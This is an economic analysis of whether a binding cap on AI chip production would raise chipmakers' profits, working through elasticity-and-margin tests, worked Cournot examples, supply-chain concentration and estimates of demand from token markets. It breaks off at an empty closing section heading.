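# Would a binding cap on AI chip output enrich the companies and states that make the chips?

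## What an output cap on AI chips would be, and who makes the chips

An output cap on AI chips is a binding legal limit on the number of accelerators, or their total computing power, that companies may produce in a given period. Accelerators are chips built to train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). No state has adopted such a cap. Researchers who want governments to be able to slow AI development are discussing the option, which they find practical because frontier models need a great deal of hardware and few companies can make it. In a November 2026 interview in Nautilus, *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the Berkeley statistician William Fithian estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months.

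Most regulation costs the regulated industry money, but a limit on output can enrich it, because buyers compete for fewer goods and bid up the price. This is why the oil states in OPEC sometimes restrict their output. A cap on chips meant to slow AI might therefore enrich the companies it restrains. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists costs to industry and financial markets among the downsides of its plan. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) uses OPEC as one of its models for managing chip production. Chip companies and their home governments will fight a cap that loses them money, but some might come to accept one that enriches them.

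### Scarcity rent, elasticity and quotas

In a made-up example, two companies together sell 100 accelerators a year at $30,000 each, close to the 2025 price of an Nvidia H100 (Scher and colleagues put sixteen at about $500,000). Each chip costs $10,000 to make, so the companies together earn $2 million a year before research and overheads.

Now suppose a government caps output at 80 accelerators. Sellers can raise the price until buyers want only 80. If that price is $40,000, the companies lose the $20,000 profit they used to make on each of the 20 accelerators they no longer sell, or $400,000 in all, but gain an extra $10,000 on each of the 80 they still sell, or $800,000. Their total profit rises to $2.4 million. The extra $10,000 is scarcity rent, the part of a price above the cost of supply that exists because output is limited.

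How far the price has to rise depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by one per cent. In the example, purchases fell by 20 per cent when the price rose by 33 per cent, an elasticity of about 0.6. Economists call demand inelastic when the figure is below one. If a price of $33,000 were enough to deter those 20 purchases, elasticity would be 2, the rent would be only $240,000, and the companies would earn $1.84 million, less than they did before the cap. Producers gain only if the rent on the chips they still sell exceeds the profit they would have made on the chips they no longer sell.

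The government also has to divide the 80 accelerators among producers. Each producer's permitted share is its quota, and a company with a quota of 50 collects the rent on 50 accelerators, however many it might have sold in open competition. A government that auctioned the permits could take much of the rent for itself.

### Who makes an accelerator

The example has only two companies, but several industries contribute to a real accelerator, and any of them could end up with the rent.

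A chip designer designs the processor, has other companies manufacture it and sells the result. Equipment makers build the machines that print circuits on silicon wafers, and materials suppliers provide the gases, quartz and coatings. A foundry, which manufactures chips to other companies' designs, turns the wafers into processors. Memory companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory in one unit. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, calls its version CoWoS.

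Every stage is highly concentrated, according to evidence that Scher and colleagues gathered in 2025 and that Koopmanschap and Barten gathered in July 2026 for *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how to enforce AI agreements.

| Stage | Leading firms and home states | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | Sole maker of the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that advanced chips require |
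| Foundry | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips in 2025 |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | The only three producers in Koopmanschap and Barten's account |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | No alternative at comparable scale or yield |
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google (United States) | Nvidia designs the vast majority |

TSMC's production of AI chips was even more concentrated in 2025 than the 90 per cent figure suggests. Most accelerators then came from versions of its five-nanometre process, which Scher and colleagues thought only two or three plants could run. ASML relies on a single supplier, the German optics firm Zeiss, for the mirrors in its machines. One machine travels in containers spread over 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an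 October 2026 article in Mint by researchers who favour a pause. China is a partial exception because it has a domestic supply chain that makes some notable AI chips, though Fithian points out that it still needs components from abroad.

The main customers for AI chips are cloud companies. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are committing over $700 billion to capital spending in 2026, most of it for AI infrastructure, according to McKinsey's *Frontiers of compute*. Cloud companies also commission custom silicon, accelerators they design for themselves, usually with a partner such as Broadcom. Google's TPU is the leading example, so a cap would restrict Google's own chip output and raise the cost of the chips it buys.

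### What published proposals provide for production

Most published plans would have governments track AI chips without limiting how many are made. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that six included production tracking and two included production caps. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, also relies on close tracking, so that new AI chips go only to monitored data centres. Under Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China, chip factories, their customers and data centres would register and submit to inspections. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, offers a guess that this would raise chip prices by "a few percent". That increase would only cover the cost of compliance, so producers would not profit from it.

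The MIRI draft also starts with tracking. An international technical body would follow each new accelerator from fabrication to installation in a declared data centre, and production would stop at any facility where tracking fails. It would continue elsewhere because Scher and colleagues want the world to keep the benefits of using the chips. They treat a ban on all new AI chips only as a fallback, in case monitoring production and preventing smuggling prove infeasible.

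The draft does contain an output cap, though. Under the seventh paragraph of its article on production, the treaty's Executive Council "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips", so that no country can build up capacity, leave the treaty and race ahead. Such a limit would still allow old chips to be replaced and approved uses to expand modestly. Only the United States and China would sit on the Council at first, and both would have to agree. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, home to half of the companies in the table, would have no vote on how much those companies may make.

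That treaty would also reduce demand for chips. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations, a scale that DeepSeek-R1 passed by early 2025. A company barred from training large models has less reason to pay a scarcity price for chips, so producers would probably gain less from a cap in this treaty than from the same cap alone.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a much more detailed mechanism for the cap. The United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and others would coordinate through an international agreement or a "Chip Producers Alliance" and allot quotas to their domestic manufacturers. Besides OPEC, their model is the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs based on projected legitimate use. A manufacturer would need a licence to produce above set thresholds, and one that exceeded its quota could lose the licence,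 be fined or be cut off from lithography tools. They also cite the US Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, which used subsidies and penalties to get farmers to grow less. A government-sanctioned cartel is a limit on competitors' total output that a state imposes, enforces or permits, so this scheme would be one whatever its purpose.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list "a maximum number of chips" among the things that factory inspections could verify, but they rate the technology for those inspections as needing significant work. They rate verified shutdowns of whole factories as ready, since satellite images and electricity use show whether a plant is running, and they sketch a worldwide moratorium on producing new AI hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten also hold that governments could halt production in the worst case,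 because so few plants are involved. A complete stop is easier to verify than a limit, but it would be harder to win the industry over to, because producers with nothing to sell collect no rent.

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers, including Fithian, proposed a different idea, which they call a hardwired pause. Factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models but are of no practical use for training. This would restrict the kind of chip made, not how many, so a producer able to switch designs might sell as many as before.

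Governments have not taken up any of this. The United States and China have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, Nautilus reported. At the end of November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an outline for legislation, while Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were promoting a bill to ban superintelligent AI. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, both proposals target AI models rather than chip output.

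### Slower growth, a freeze or a cut

"A cap" can mean very different things for producers, depending on where governments set it.

The mildest version lets output grow each year, but more slowly than it otherwise would, for example by 25 per cent when it would have doubled. A cap like this can easily have no effect. If a shortage of memory or packaging already holds growth to 20 per cent, a legal limit of 25 per cent changes nothing. The production stage that limits how many accelerators the industry can make is the bottleneck, and a cap has an effect only if it allows less output than the bottleneck does.

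A freeze holds yearly output at today's level, but the installed base, meaning the accelerators already sold and still in use, keeps growing because each year's production adds to it. Epoch AI, a research group, counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, a figure that Koopmanschap and Barten use. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years, or slightly more than threefold a year. At that pace, about two-thirds of the computing power at the end of a year is less than a year old. If production were then frozen, the installed base would still grow by another two-thirds over the next twelve months, less whatever owners retire (own arithmetic).

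A cut sets output below today's level. On these numbers, the limit in the MIRI draft, replacement plus modest expansion, would be a deep cut, though it may sound like a freeze. Scher and colleagues give AI chips a working life of a few years. If chips last four years, replacing a quarter of the installed base each year would take little more than a third of current output (own arithmetic again). The forecast may well be too high, but the result does not depend heavily on it. If the installed base had only doubled over the year, replacement would still take only half of current output.

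### What a cap would count

Governments would also have to choose a unit, and producers would adapt to whichever one they chose.

The obvious cap, on the number of finished chips, would only loosely limit computing power, because chips improve. According to Astral Codex Ten, the price of a given amount of chip computing power falls by 30 per cent a year. A designer limited to a million chips would make each one as large and powerful as it could and charge more for it. Packaging also makes chips harder to count, since one unit can hold several processors.

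Wafers are harder to redefine, and Al Ramiah and colleagues already propose that chipmakers log every batch. But some of the same manufacturing processes are also used for smartphone chips, so inspectors would need to know which wafers carry AI processors. Better chip designs would still get more computing out of each wafer.

One advantage of capping stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is that only three companies make them. Scher and colleagues suggest HBM production as one place to start monitoring, and note that a large HBM capacity is one of the features that identify an AI chip. The obvious way for chip designers to respond to a limit on stacks is to design chips that need fewer of them.

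Computing power comes closest to what a safety regulator cares about, at the price of an agreed formula. The MIRI draft measures it in H100-equivalents, one being the capacity of a single Nvidia H100: 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. It also gives the figure as total processing performance (TPP), which is

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second × bit length of the numbers

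For the H100 this comes to 2 × 494.5 × 16, or 15,824. The formula multiplies by bit length because chips handle shorter numbers faster. Without that factor, a chip that ran twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones would score twice as high when measured on 8-bit numbers.

The choice of unit would matter less than usual under the MIRI draft treaty, because the treaty also restricts research into faster AI chips and better fabrication. If chip designs don't improve, a limit on chips has much the same effect as a limit on computing power. Without a research ban, the unit helps determine which companies profit. A limit on chips favours the designer that fits the most computing power into each chip, while a limit on memory stacks would give the scarce permits to SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

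## When a cap raises producers' total profit and when it cuts it

In the earlier example of two companies selling 100 accelerators, a cap at 80 raised their total profit when elasticity was about 0.6 and cut it when elasticity was 2. The elasticity at which the cap leaves total profit unchanged lies between those values and depends on the producers' profit margin.

### The elasticity-and-margin test

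Suppose producers sell Q accelerators at price P, and each costs c to make. If they make one fewer, they lose the profit on it, P − c, but they can charge more for the rest. With an elasticity of e, the price must rise by 1/e per cent before buyers give up 1 per cent of their purchases. Removing one accelerator out of Q therefore raises the price by P/(e × Q), and collecting that on all the others brings in about P/e. The cut pays if P/e is greater than P − c, or in other words if

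e < P / (P − c)

The right-hand side is the inverse of the margin. In the two-company example the margin was two-thirds, so the threshold was 1.5.

Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 74.8 per cent in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). At a margin of 75 per cent, the threshold elasticity is 1.33, so producers' profit can rise even if demand is somewhat elastic and their revenue falls. Suppose elasticity is 1.2 and the price rises by 1 per cent. For every $100 of initial sales, producers lose about 20 cents of revenue, but making 1.2 per cent fewer chips cuts their $25 production cost by 30 cents.

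The test in this form only works for small cuts. For larger ones, antitrust economists have a formula for the share of sales that a "hypothetical cartel", as *Generalized Critical Loss for Market Definition* puts it, could lose before a price rise became unprofitable. *A Critical Analysis of Critical Loss Analysis* (O'Brien and Wickelgren, 2003) gives it as X / (X + m), where X is the price rise and m the margin. Solving for X gives the price rise that producers need to break even on a cap. At a 75 per cent margin, they need 8 per cent if the cap removes a tenth of output, 25 per cent if it removes a quarter and 75 per cent if it removes half (own arithmetic).

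High margins do not by themselves show that an industry would lose from a cap. Each lost sale forfeits more profit, but if companies set prices to maximise profit, high margins also imply that customers are less sensitive to price. Merging companies have cited high margins in American courts to argue that raising prices would lose them money. When two makers of chewing tobacco wanted to merge, their expert put their margins at 55 per cent or more and the elasticity of the whole market at 2.3, and concluded that even a monopolist would lose money by raising prices 5 per cent. O'Brien and Wickelgren, then economists at the US Federal Trade Commission, pointed out that the two figures contradict each other. A company that maximises profit sets its price where its customers' elasticity equals the inverse of its margin, which here is at most 1.82. The elasticity of the whole market must be lower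 still, because some of the customers that one brand loses go to another.

The same reasoning applied to Nvidia gives an elasticity of about 1.34 for its own customers and a lower one for accelerators as a whole. That would put the industry just inside the range where a cap raises total profit. But O'Brien and Wickelgren also explain that the inference can fail when a company has no spare capacity, and the inference assumes that the company charges as much as it profitably could. It is doubtful that Nvidia has spare capacity or that it charges that much.

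### A worked example

Whether a cap raises producers' total profit depends on how many producers compete and how tight the cap is. For example, suppose buyers purchase Q accelerators when the price is P = 100 − Q, and each accelerator costs 20 to make. The figures in this example are this report's own calculations.

| Output | Price | Revenue | Joint profit | Elasticity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
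| 60 | 40 | 2,400 | 1,200 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,500 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 40 | 60 | 2,400 | 1,600 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 30 | 70 | 2,100 | 1,500 | 2.33 | 1.40 |
| 20 | 80 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 4.00 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 90 | 900 | 700 | 9.00 | 1.29 |

A monopolist would make 40 accelerators and earn a profit of 1,600, the highest total profit producers could make together. At that output, elasticity exactly equals the threshold. Cutting output from 50 to 40 reduces revenue by 100 but saves 200 in production costs, so profit rises by 100.

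Three equal competitors would produce more. In the standard Cournot model, each company chooses its output assuming its rivals will keep theirs unchanged. If two companies make 20 each, the price is 60 minus the third's output, and the third earns the most profit by making 20 as well. Together they make 60, sell at 40 and earn a total profit of 1,200, or 400 each.

If a government capped output anywhere between 20 and 60, the three companies' total profit would be higher than in open competition. It would be highest with a cap of 40. A cap of 30 would still raise it by 300, but a cap of 10 would cut it by 500. In this example, the limit in the MIRI draft treaty, which is little more than a third of current output, would leave total profit about the same. A monopolist would already be producing 40, so any binding cap would cut its profit.

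The accelerator industry falls between these two cases, probably nearer to monopoly. One firm supplies about 86 per cent of accelerators, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain. If that firm already restricts its output to keep prices up, a cap would add less to producers' total profit.

A cap's effect on profit depends on what producers would have sold without it, which in a fast-growing market may be far more than they sell today. Suppose a government freezes output at 60 while demand doubles every year, meaning that buyers want twice as many accelerators at any given price. After one year the three companies earn 3,000 under the freeze, against 2,400 without it. After two years they earn 3,900, against 4,800. Once demand has more than tripled, they earn less with the freeze than without it. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia expects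 its revenue to grow by about 75 per cent in its next fiscal year, and two years of growth at that rate would slightly more than triple it. So a freeze that the industry welcomed at first could reduce its profits within a few years, though the exact timing in this example depends on an invented demand curve.

Whether a cap raises total profit depends partly on the shape of the demand curve. If the curve is a straight line, elasticity rises as output falls, so cuts beyond a certain point always reduce profit. Economists often assume a constant elasticity instead, because a single number is easier to estimate. O'Brien and Wickelgren found that the two assumptions gave quite different answers about which price increases would be profitable. They warn that in most cases the true shape is unknown.

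A constant elasticity below one gives absurd results for large cuts, because every cut raises revenue and lowers costs, so profit keeps growing as output approaches zero. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in the October quarter, or about $430 billion a year. At a constant elasticity of 0.6, buyers would pay about $2 trillion a year for a tenth as many chips, and $43 trillion for a thousandth as many (own arithmetic). Buyers would run out of money or find another way to get the work done long before then, so elasticity must eventually rise as output falls. An estimate made at today's prices is therefore a reasonable guide to a 10 per cent cut but a poor one to a 70 per cent cut.

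### Suppliers' profits are part of the total

A test of whether the whole supply chain gains from a cap should exclude suppliers' profits from c. Nvidia counts everything it pays for memory as a cost, but some of that money is profit for SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron, and they lose it if the accelerator is never made. Excluding these profits from c makes the margin larger and the threshold lower, so a cap raises the chain's total profit over a narrower range of elasticities.

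Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* attributes $2,900 of the chip's cost to memory and $1,100 to packaging. Nvidia's margin on the chip is about 80 per cent, which implies a price of around $32,000. Using Nvidia's costs, the threshold is 1.25. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the $6,400 is profit for suppliers. The chain's true cost is then $3,200, its margin is 90 per cent, and the threshold falls to 1.11 (own arithmetic). Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52 per cent in early 2024 to 63 per cent in late 2025. If memory makers earn high margins, Nvidia's accounts have therefore become a poorer guide to the whole chain's profits.

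Producers' savings also depend on how much warning they get. *Recent Observations About Critical Loss Analysis*, published on the US Justice Department's website, uses variable cost to approximate the costs that companies save by selling less over the period in question. A chip factory costs about as much to build whether or not it runs at full capacity. If a cap arrives without warning, the money is already spent, and producers save little more than materials and power. If governments announce the cap several years ahead, companies can avoid building the factory. Producers should therefore prefer a long notice period, while people who fear that dangerous AI is close will want a short one.

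A sudden cap would also be a problem for Nvidia, which by October 2026 had promised its suppliers $390 billion for components and manufacturing capacity. Unless its contracts or the law released it, Nvidia would still have to pay suppliers for chips it could no longer make. Those payments would only move money from one producer in the supply chain to another.

### Successive margins

When several companies in a chain each have market power, the industry may already make less than the amount that would maximise its total profit. In the worked example, suppose one monopolist makes the essential component at a cost of 20 and sells it to a second monopolist, the designer, which has no other costs. The supplier earns most by charging 60. The designer treats that 60 as its cost, makes only 20 accelerators and sells them at 80. The supplier earns 800 and the designer 400, for a joint profit of 1,200.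 A single company owning both stages would earn 1,600. Economists call this double marginalisation. Each company adds its own margin and ignores the sales the other loses as a result.

Capping output at 10 would reduce joint profit from 1,200 to 700. Someone who looked only at the designer's accounts, though, would expect a small cut to leave profit almost unchanged, because the designer's margin of 25 per cent gives a threshold of 4, equal to the elasticity at that price. The whole chain's margin is 75 per cent, which gives a threshold of 1.33, far below the elasticity, so even a small cut lowers joint profit.

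The real supply chain has the concentrated stages that this problem requires. *Artificial Intelligence* measures their concentration with an index that sums the squares of companies' market shares, so that a monopoly scores 10,000. High-bandwidth memory scores 4,174, and advanced packaging, about 90 per cent of which is TSMC's, scores 8,100. The index doesn't measure how these companies bargain. A supplier and a designer can avoid double marginalisation if their contract fixes the quantity as well as the price, because they can then agree on the output that maximises their combined profit and bargain only over how to split it. Nvidia's multiyear agreements to buy memory may work this way. Its relationship with TSMC is harder to judge from outside. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that the two companies had no legal contract and relied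 on "rough justice", with Nvidia sometimes getting the better of a deal and sometimes the worse.

### Bottlenecks

Output may also be below the level that maximises producers' joint profit simply because the industry can't make any more. In 2025 the four largest chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used about 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic production, according to evidence cited in *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video generation. Memory and packaging are therefore the likely bottlenecks, and new factories take years to build. In November 2026 Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that demand still exceeded supply.

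In the worked example, suppose the bottleneck limits output to 30. Producers then sell at a price of 70 and earn a profit of 1,500, which is more than they would earn at the output of 60 that would otherwise result from competition. A cap of 25 would reduce their profit by 125, because the bottleneck already creates the scarcity that a cap is supposed to create, and slightly more of it than producers would choose.

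But bottlenecks ease over time. Nvidia's supply commitments more than tripled in six months, from $119 billion to $390 billion, and Kress said the company might help suppliers expand faster by prepaying them or in other ways. If capacity in the example grew from 30 to 60, competition would push profit down from 1,500 to 1,200. With a cap at 40, profit would rise to 1,600 instead. So a cap that has no effect when it becomes law can be worth a lot to producers a few years later.

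### Raising prices without a cap

So far the example has assumed that producers charge the market-clearing price, at which demand equals supply. Huang told Patel that Nvidia doesn't. He said it never sells to the highest bidder and keeps to a price it has quoted even if demand "goes through the roof". It fills orders mostly first come, first served, with some adjustment for customers whose data centres aren't ready. He said he does this because he would rather be dependable. Nvidia's recent accounts are consistent with at least part of this. The company has been absorbing higher component costs to honour old orders, and expects its gross margin to fall to 71 or 72 per cent before new prices take effect in its 2028 fiscal year.

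A company in this position could earn more by raising its price, even without a cap. Suppose the producers in the example can make only 30 accelerators but charge 60 instead of the market-clearing price of 70. Their profit is 1,200, and buyers who want another ten accelerators have to wait. At a price of 70, their profit would be 1,500. Now suppose a government caps output at 25 and the producers raise their price to the new market-clearing level of 75. Their profit rises by 175 to 1,375, which is still 125 less than they could have earned by charging 70 without the cap.

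A cap might still give Nvidia an occasion to raise prices, since customers may resent an increase less when they can blame the law. But Nvidia may also hold prices down to avoid pushing its largest customers towards custom chips. In that case it might continue to do so under a cap, and the buyers who got Nvidia's chips would keep much of the scarcity rent. When an analyst asked in November whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to defend its market share against custom chips, Kress avoided the question.

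### What a company can't do alone

Competitors need a government to make them cut output, even when the cut would raise their total profit. The first reason is that most of the benefit of one company's cut goes to its rivals. If one of the three Cournot competitors cut its output from 20 to 19 while the other two stayed at 20, its own profit would fall from 400 to 399, and each rival's profit would rise by 20.

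A private agreement would not hold for long either, even if it were legal. If the three companies agreed to make 40 in total, they would earn about 533 each. But if one company doubled its output while the other two kept to the agreement, it would earn 711 and they would earn 356 each, less than they earned before the agreement. A law that sets quotas and punishes overproduction removes this temptation, if inspectors can count the chips.

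The second obstacle, which a monopolist also faces, is that high prices attract new producers. If the three companies held their output at 40 and an outsider added 10, the price would fall from 60 to 50 and the companies' joint profit from 1,600 to 1,200, erasing the entire gain. A cap that covers entrants prevents this, but one that leaves out a group of producers, such as China's, does not and would even encourage that group to expand.

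The third obstacle is that a company cannot easily convince buyers that it will make fewer chips in future, because they know it can change its mind. A legal limit is harder to reverse. Since AI chips last for several years, buyers who expect them to be scarce next year too should be willing to pay more for this year's.

The limit's credibility depends on how it is written. Al Ramiah and colleagues would let governments adjust quotas as demand, stockpiles and their assessment of the risk change. This is sensible for safety but gives producers much less to rely on. But chips might stay scarce even after the limit is lifted. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that lifting a quota may not produce more chips for several years if factories are already at full capacity, and companies have little reason to build factories they aren't allowed to use.

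### Published models

There appears to be no published model of how an output cap would affect AI chipmakers' profits. Proposals for caps mention OPEC mainly as evidence that a group of states can manage the supply of an important resource. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* uses it that way in discussing a compute reserve, a public body that would buy up advanced chips and resell them or rent out their computing power. The reserve would set the price AI companies pay, so it could keep the scarcity rent.

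*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) contains the closest model, a scheme that would limit how many computing operations AI companies use and let them trade permits. Its theorems imply that companies would use less computing than without the scheme, and its simulations suggest that participants might even end up better off. But the cap applies to buyers of computing power, and the possible gain would go to them, not to chipmakers.

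*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models the companies that develop large AI models, the firms that build products on them, and consumers. In the model, cheaper computing always raises the developers' profits but can hurt the firms that build on their models, partly because the developer may charge them more. A chip cap would make computing more expensive, so in this model it would hurt the developers, who are among the chip industry's most important customers, but might help some of the firms that build on their models. The paper does not model chipmakers or their profits.

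## How much buyers cut back when accelerators cost more

A cap's effect on profit depends on the price elasticity of demand for accelerators, but there appears to be no published estimate of it. The closest substitutes are rough estimates of the elasticity for AI services that run on accelerators. Using them requires a way to infer demand for accelerators from demand for those services.

### Derived demand

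Companies buy accelerators to sell or use the computing the chips produce. Marshall called this kind of demand "derived" in *Principles of Economics* (1890). In his example, the demand for plasterers derives from the demand for new houses.

A rise in the price of accelerators reduces purchases in two ways. It makes computing more expensive, so customers buy less of it. If chips account for a share s of the cost of computing, a 1 per cent rise in their price raises that cost by s per cent. Data-centre operators also find ways to use fewer chips for the same amount of computing, for example by keeping each chip busy for more hours or paying engineers to write more efficient software. The ease of substitution is the percentage by which operators cut their use of chips, relative to other inputs, when chips become 1 per cent more expensive relative to those inputs. The Marshall–Allen formula adds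 the two effects:

elasticity for chips = s × elasticity for computing + (1 − s) × ease of substitution

*Factor Price Elasticity of Demand* (St John 2025) combines the same three quantities in what it describes as the fundamental law of factor demand. If chips make up 60 per cent of the cost, the elasticity for computing is 1.5 and the ease of substitution is 0.2, then the elasticity for chips is 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.98. So demand for chips can be slightly inelastic even when customers are quite sensitive to the price of computing.

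The formula assumes that operators pass their costs on and that the price of everything else in a data centre stays the same. The second assumption is doubtful under a cap, because operators with fewer chips to house would need less power and fewer buildings. If those became cheaper, chipmakers could raise their own prices further before customers paid more, and the formula would overstate the elasticity.

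A share of 60 per cent is close to current estimates. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that servers account for 60 per cent of the total cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre in May 2026. Servers contain more than accelerators, so the chips' share must be somewhat lower. ARPU's *Where is the AI Money Actually Going?* cites an estimate by the investment firm Bridgewater that chips take about 56 per cent of spending on AI infrastructure. The share is higher if the equipment has to be replaced sooner. In Epoch AI's model, the data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year, but $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years. If s is only 0.5, the elasticity in the example falls from 0.98 to 0.85.

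The figure of 0.2 for substitution is an assumption, and operators might substitute more than that. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol model did much of the work of rewriting low-level software, which helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20 per cent. But OpenAI had good reason to make such savings without a cap, and only the additional savings that companies make because chips cost more count as substitution.

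### Estimates from the token market

AI companies bill software developers by the token, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes. Most of the evidence on how buyers respond to token prices comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compares companies that sell access to the same open model, one that anyone may run. It relates each seller's daily token sales to its price across 32,539 observations, controlling for everything that affected a model on a given day. It estimates an elasticity of 1.11, with a margin of error that puts it between roughly 0.7 and 1.5. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, by the newsletter writer whoisnnamdi, finds an elasticity of almost exactly one.

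The 1.11 elasticity mostly measures how readily customers switch sellers. A developer who can buy the same model for less from another company has little reason to stay, and OpenRouter automatically sends some requests to cheaper sellers. A chip cap would raise costs for every seller, so customers would save much less by switching. Demirer and colleagues expect the market-wide elasticity to be substantially smaller than their estimate, at least in the short run.

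*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a paper written under a faculty adviser at New York University, estimates demand for AI models from 27 weeks of data. It groups 53 models into 20 products, such as one company's cheapest models. On average, a product's sales fell by 0.78 per cent when its own price rose by 1 per cent. The estimated fall is 1.10 per cent if Lisk assumes a smaller market outside OpenRouter.

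This figure also includes switching, but Lisk's equation can be used to calculate the response without it. If every product's price rose by 10 per cent, total usage on OpenRouter would fall by only about 1 per cent (own arithmetic). That is too low to take literally. Lisk's method removes anything that affects all products in the same week, including a general rise in prices, so his data contain almost no information about the effect of such a rise, which is the case that matters for a cap.

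Other papers assume an elasticity. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), a set of scenarios for power use, puts it at 0.2 to 0.7 for AI computing, by analogy with internet services. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), by contrast, treats demand as elastic because cheaper computing makes new uses worthwhile. Both may be right about different customers. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) argues, without estimates, that independent developers are very sensitive to price and that large companies that have built AI into their products are much less so.

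### Falling token prices and rising usage

On 17 November 2026 Kress told investors that token prices had fallen nearly 60 per cent since May while usage climbed, Observer reported. Many people in the industry read this as evidence of elastic demand. They often cite the Jevons paradox, in which total consumption of a resource rises because it has become cheaper to use.

But usage would have grown even at constant prices, because the models improved and more companies adopted them. Suppose usage tripled over the period. If the price cut caused all of that growth, the elasticity was about 1.2. If usage would have doubled anyway, the price cut caused only a further 50% increase, and the elasticity was about 0.44 (own arithmetic). Doubling without a price cut is plausible, because in Lisk's data weekly usage tripled in six months while the listed prices of individual models barely moved.

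Comparing changes in price and sales can give a misleading picture of how buyers respond to price, as the memory market shows. In the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix shipped about 10 per cent more memory than in the previous quarter at prices more than 20 per cent higher, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*. Shipments and prices both rose because demand grew faster than supply, not because higher prices led customers to buy more.

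Token prices also vary by model and do not all move together. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI cut the price of Luna, its cheapest GPT-5.6 model, by 80 per cent and the price of the mid-range Terra by 20 per cent, but left the price of Sol, the most powerful, unchanged. In November the software developer Simon Willison noted that the prices of Google's main Gemini 4 models were due to double on 1 December. The average token price can fall because customers move to cheaper models. A token can also get cheaper because it takes less computing to produce, which is weak evidence of how buyers would respond if computing itself became more expensive. Kress reported in the same call that rental rates for Nvidia's chips had gone up.

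OpenAI's summer discounts come closer to an experiment. From late July to mid-August, developers could buy Terra through OpenRouter at 60 per cent off and Luna at 90 per cent off for most of the period. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily usage of Terra rose to 5.6 times its earlier level and Luna's to 13.8 times, while usage of Sol, released the same day but not discounted, rose by about a tenth. If the discounts caused all of the increase, the elasticities were about 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna (own arithmetic). But about three-quarters of the two models' gain in market share came from other companies' models. A cap gives customers no discounted product to switch to, so these figures are also too high for the market as a whole.

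### Short run and long run

Buyers usually respond more to a price rise the longer it lasts. When petrol gets more expensive, for example, drivers can't replace their cars immediately. Published estimates generally put the price elasticity of demand for oil below 0.3 in the short run and higher, though still below one, in the long run. This low elasticity is a large part of why OPEC's quotas can be profitable.

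In the short run, demand for accelerators may be similarly inelastic. A company that has secured a site and a power connection loses money every month that the building stands empty. It could wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips, which comes out about every two years, but *Photons = Tokens* (2026) argues that buyers cannot afford to wait while capacity is scarce. Nvidia also has more orders than it can fill at its current prices, so a modest price increase might shorten the queue without reducing sales.

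Customers can cut back more over several years than in the short run, because they have time to build smaller models, write more efficient software or drop unprofitable uses. Demirer and colleagues warn that their short-run estimates may miss this, since companies take time to decide how much to use AI. However, customers may cut back less when prices rise than they expanded when prices fell. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes how cheap tokens lead developers to build AI agents that use many more tokens per task. Once a company has reorganised its work around such agents, it may keep paying for them when prices rise.

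### Would buyers pay the higher price?

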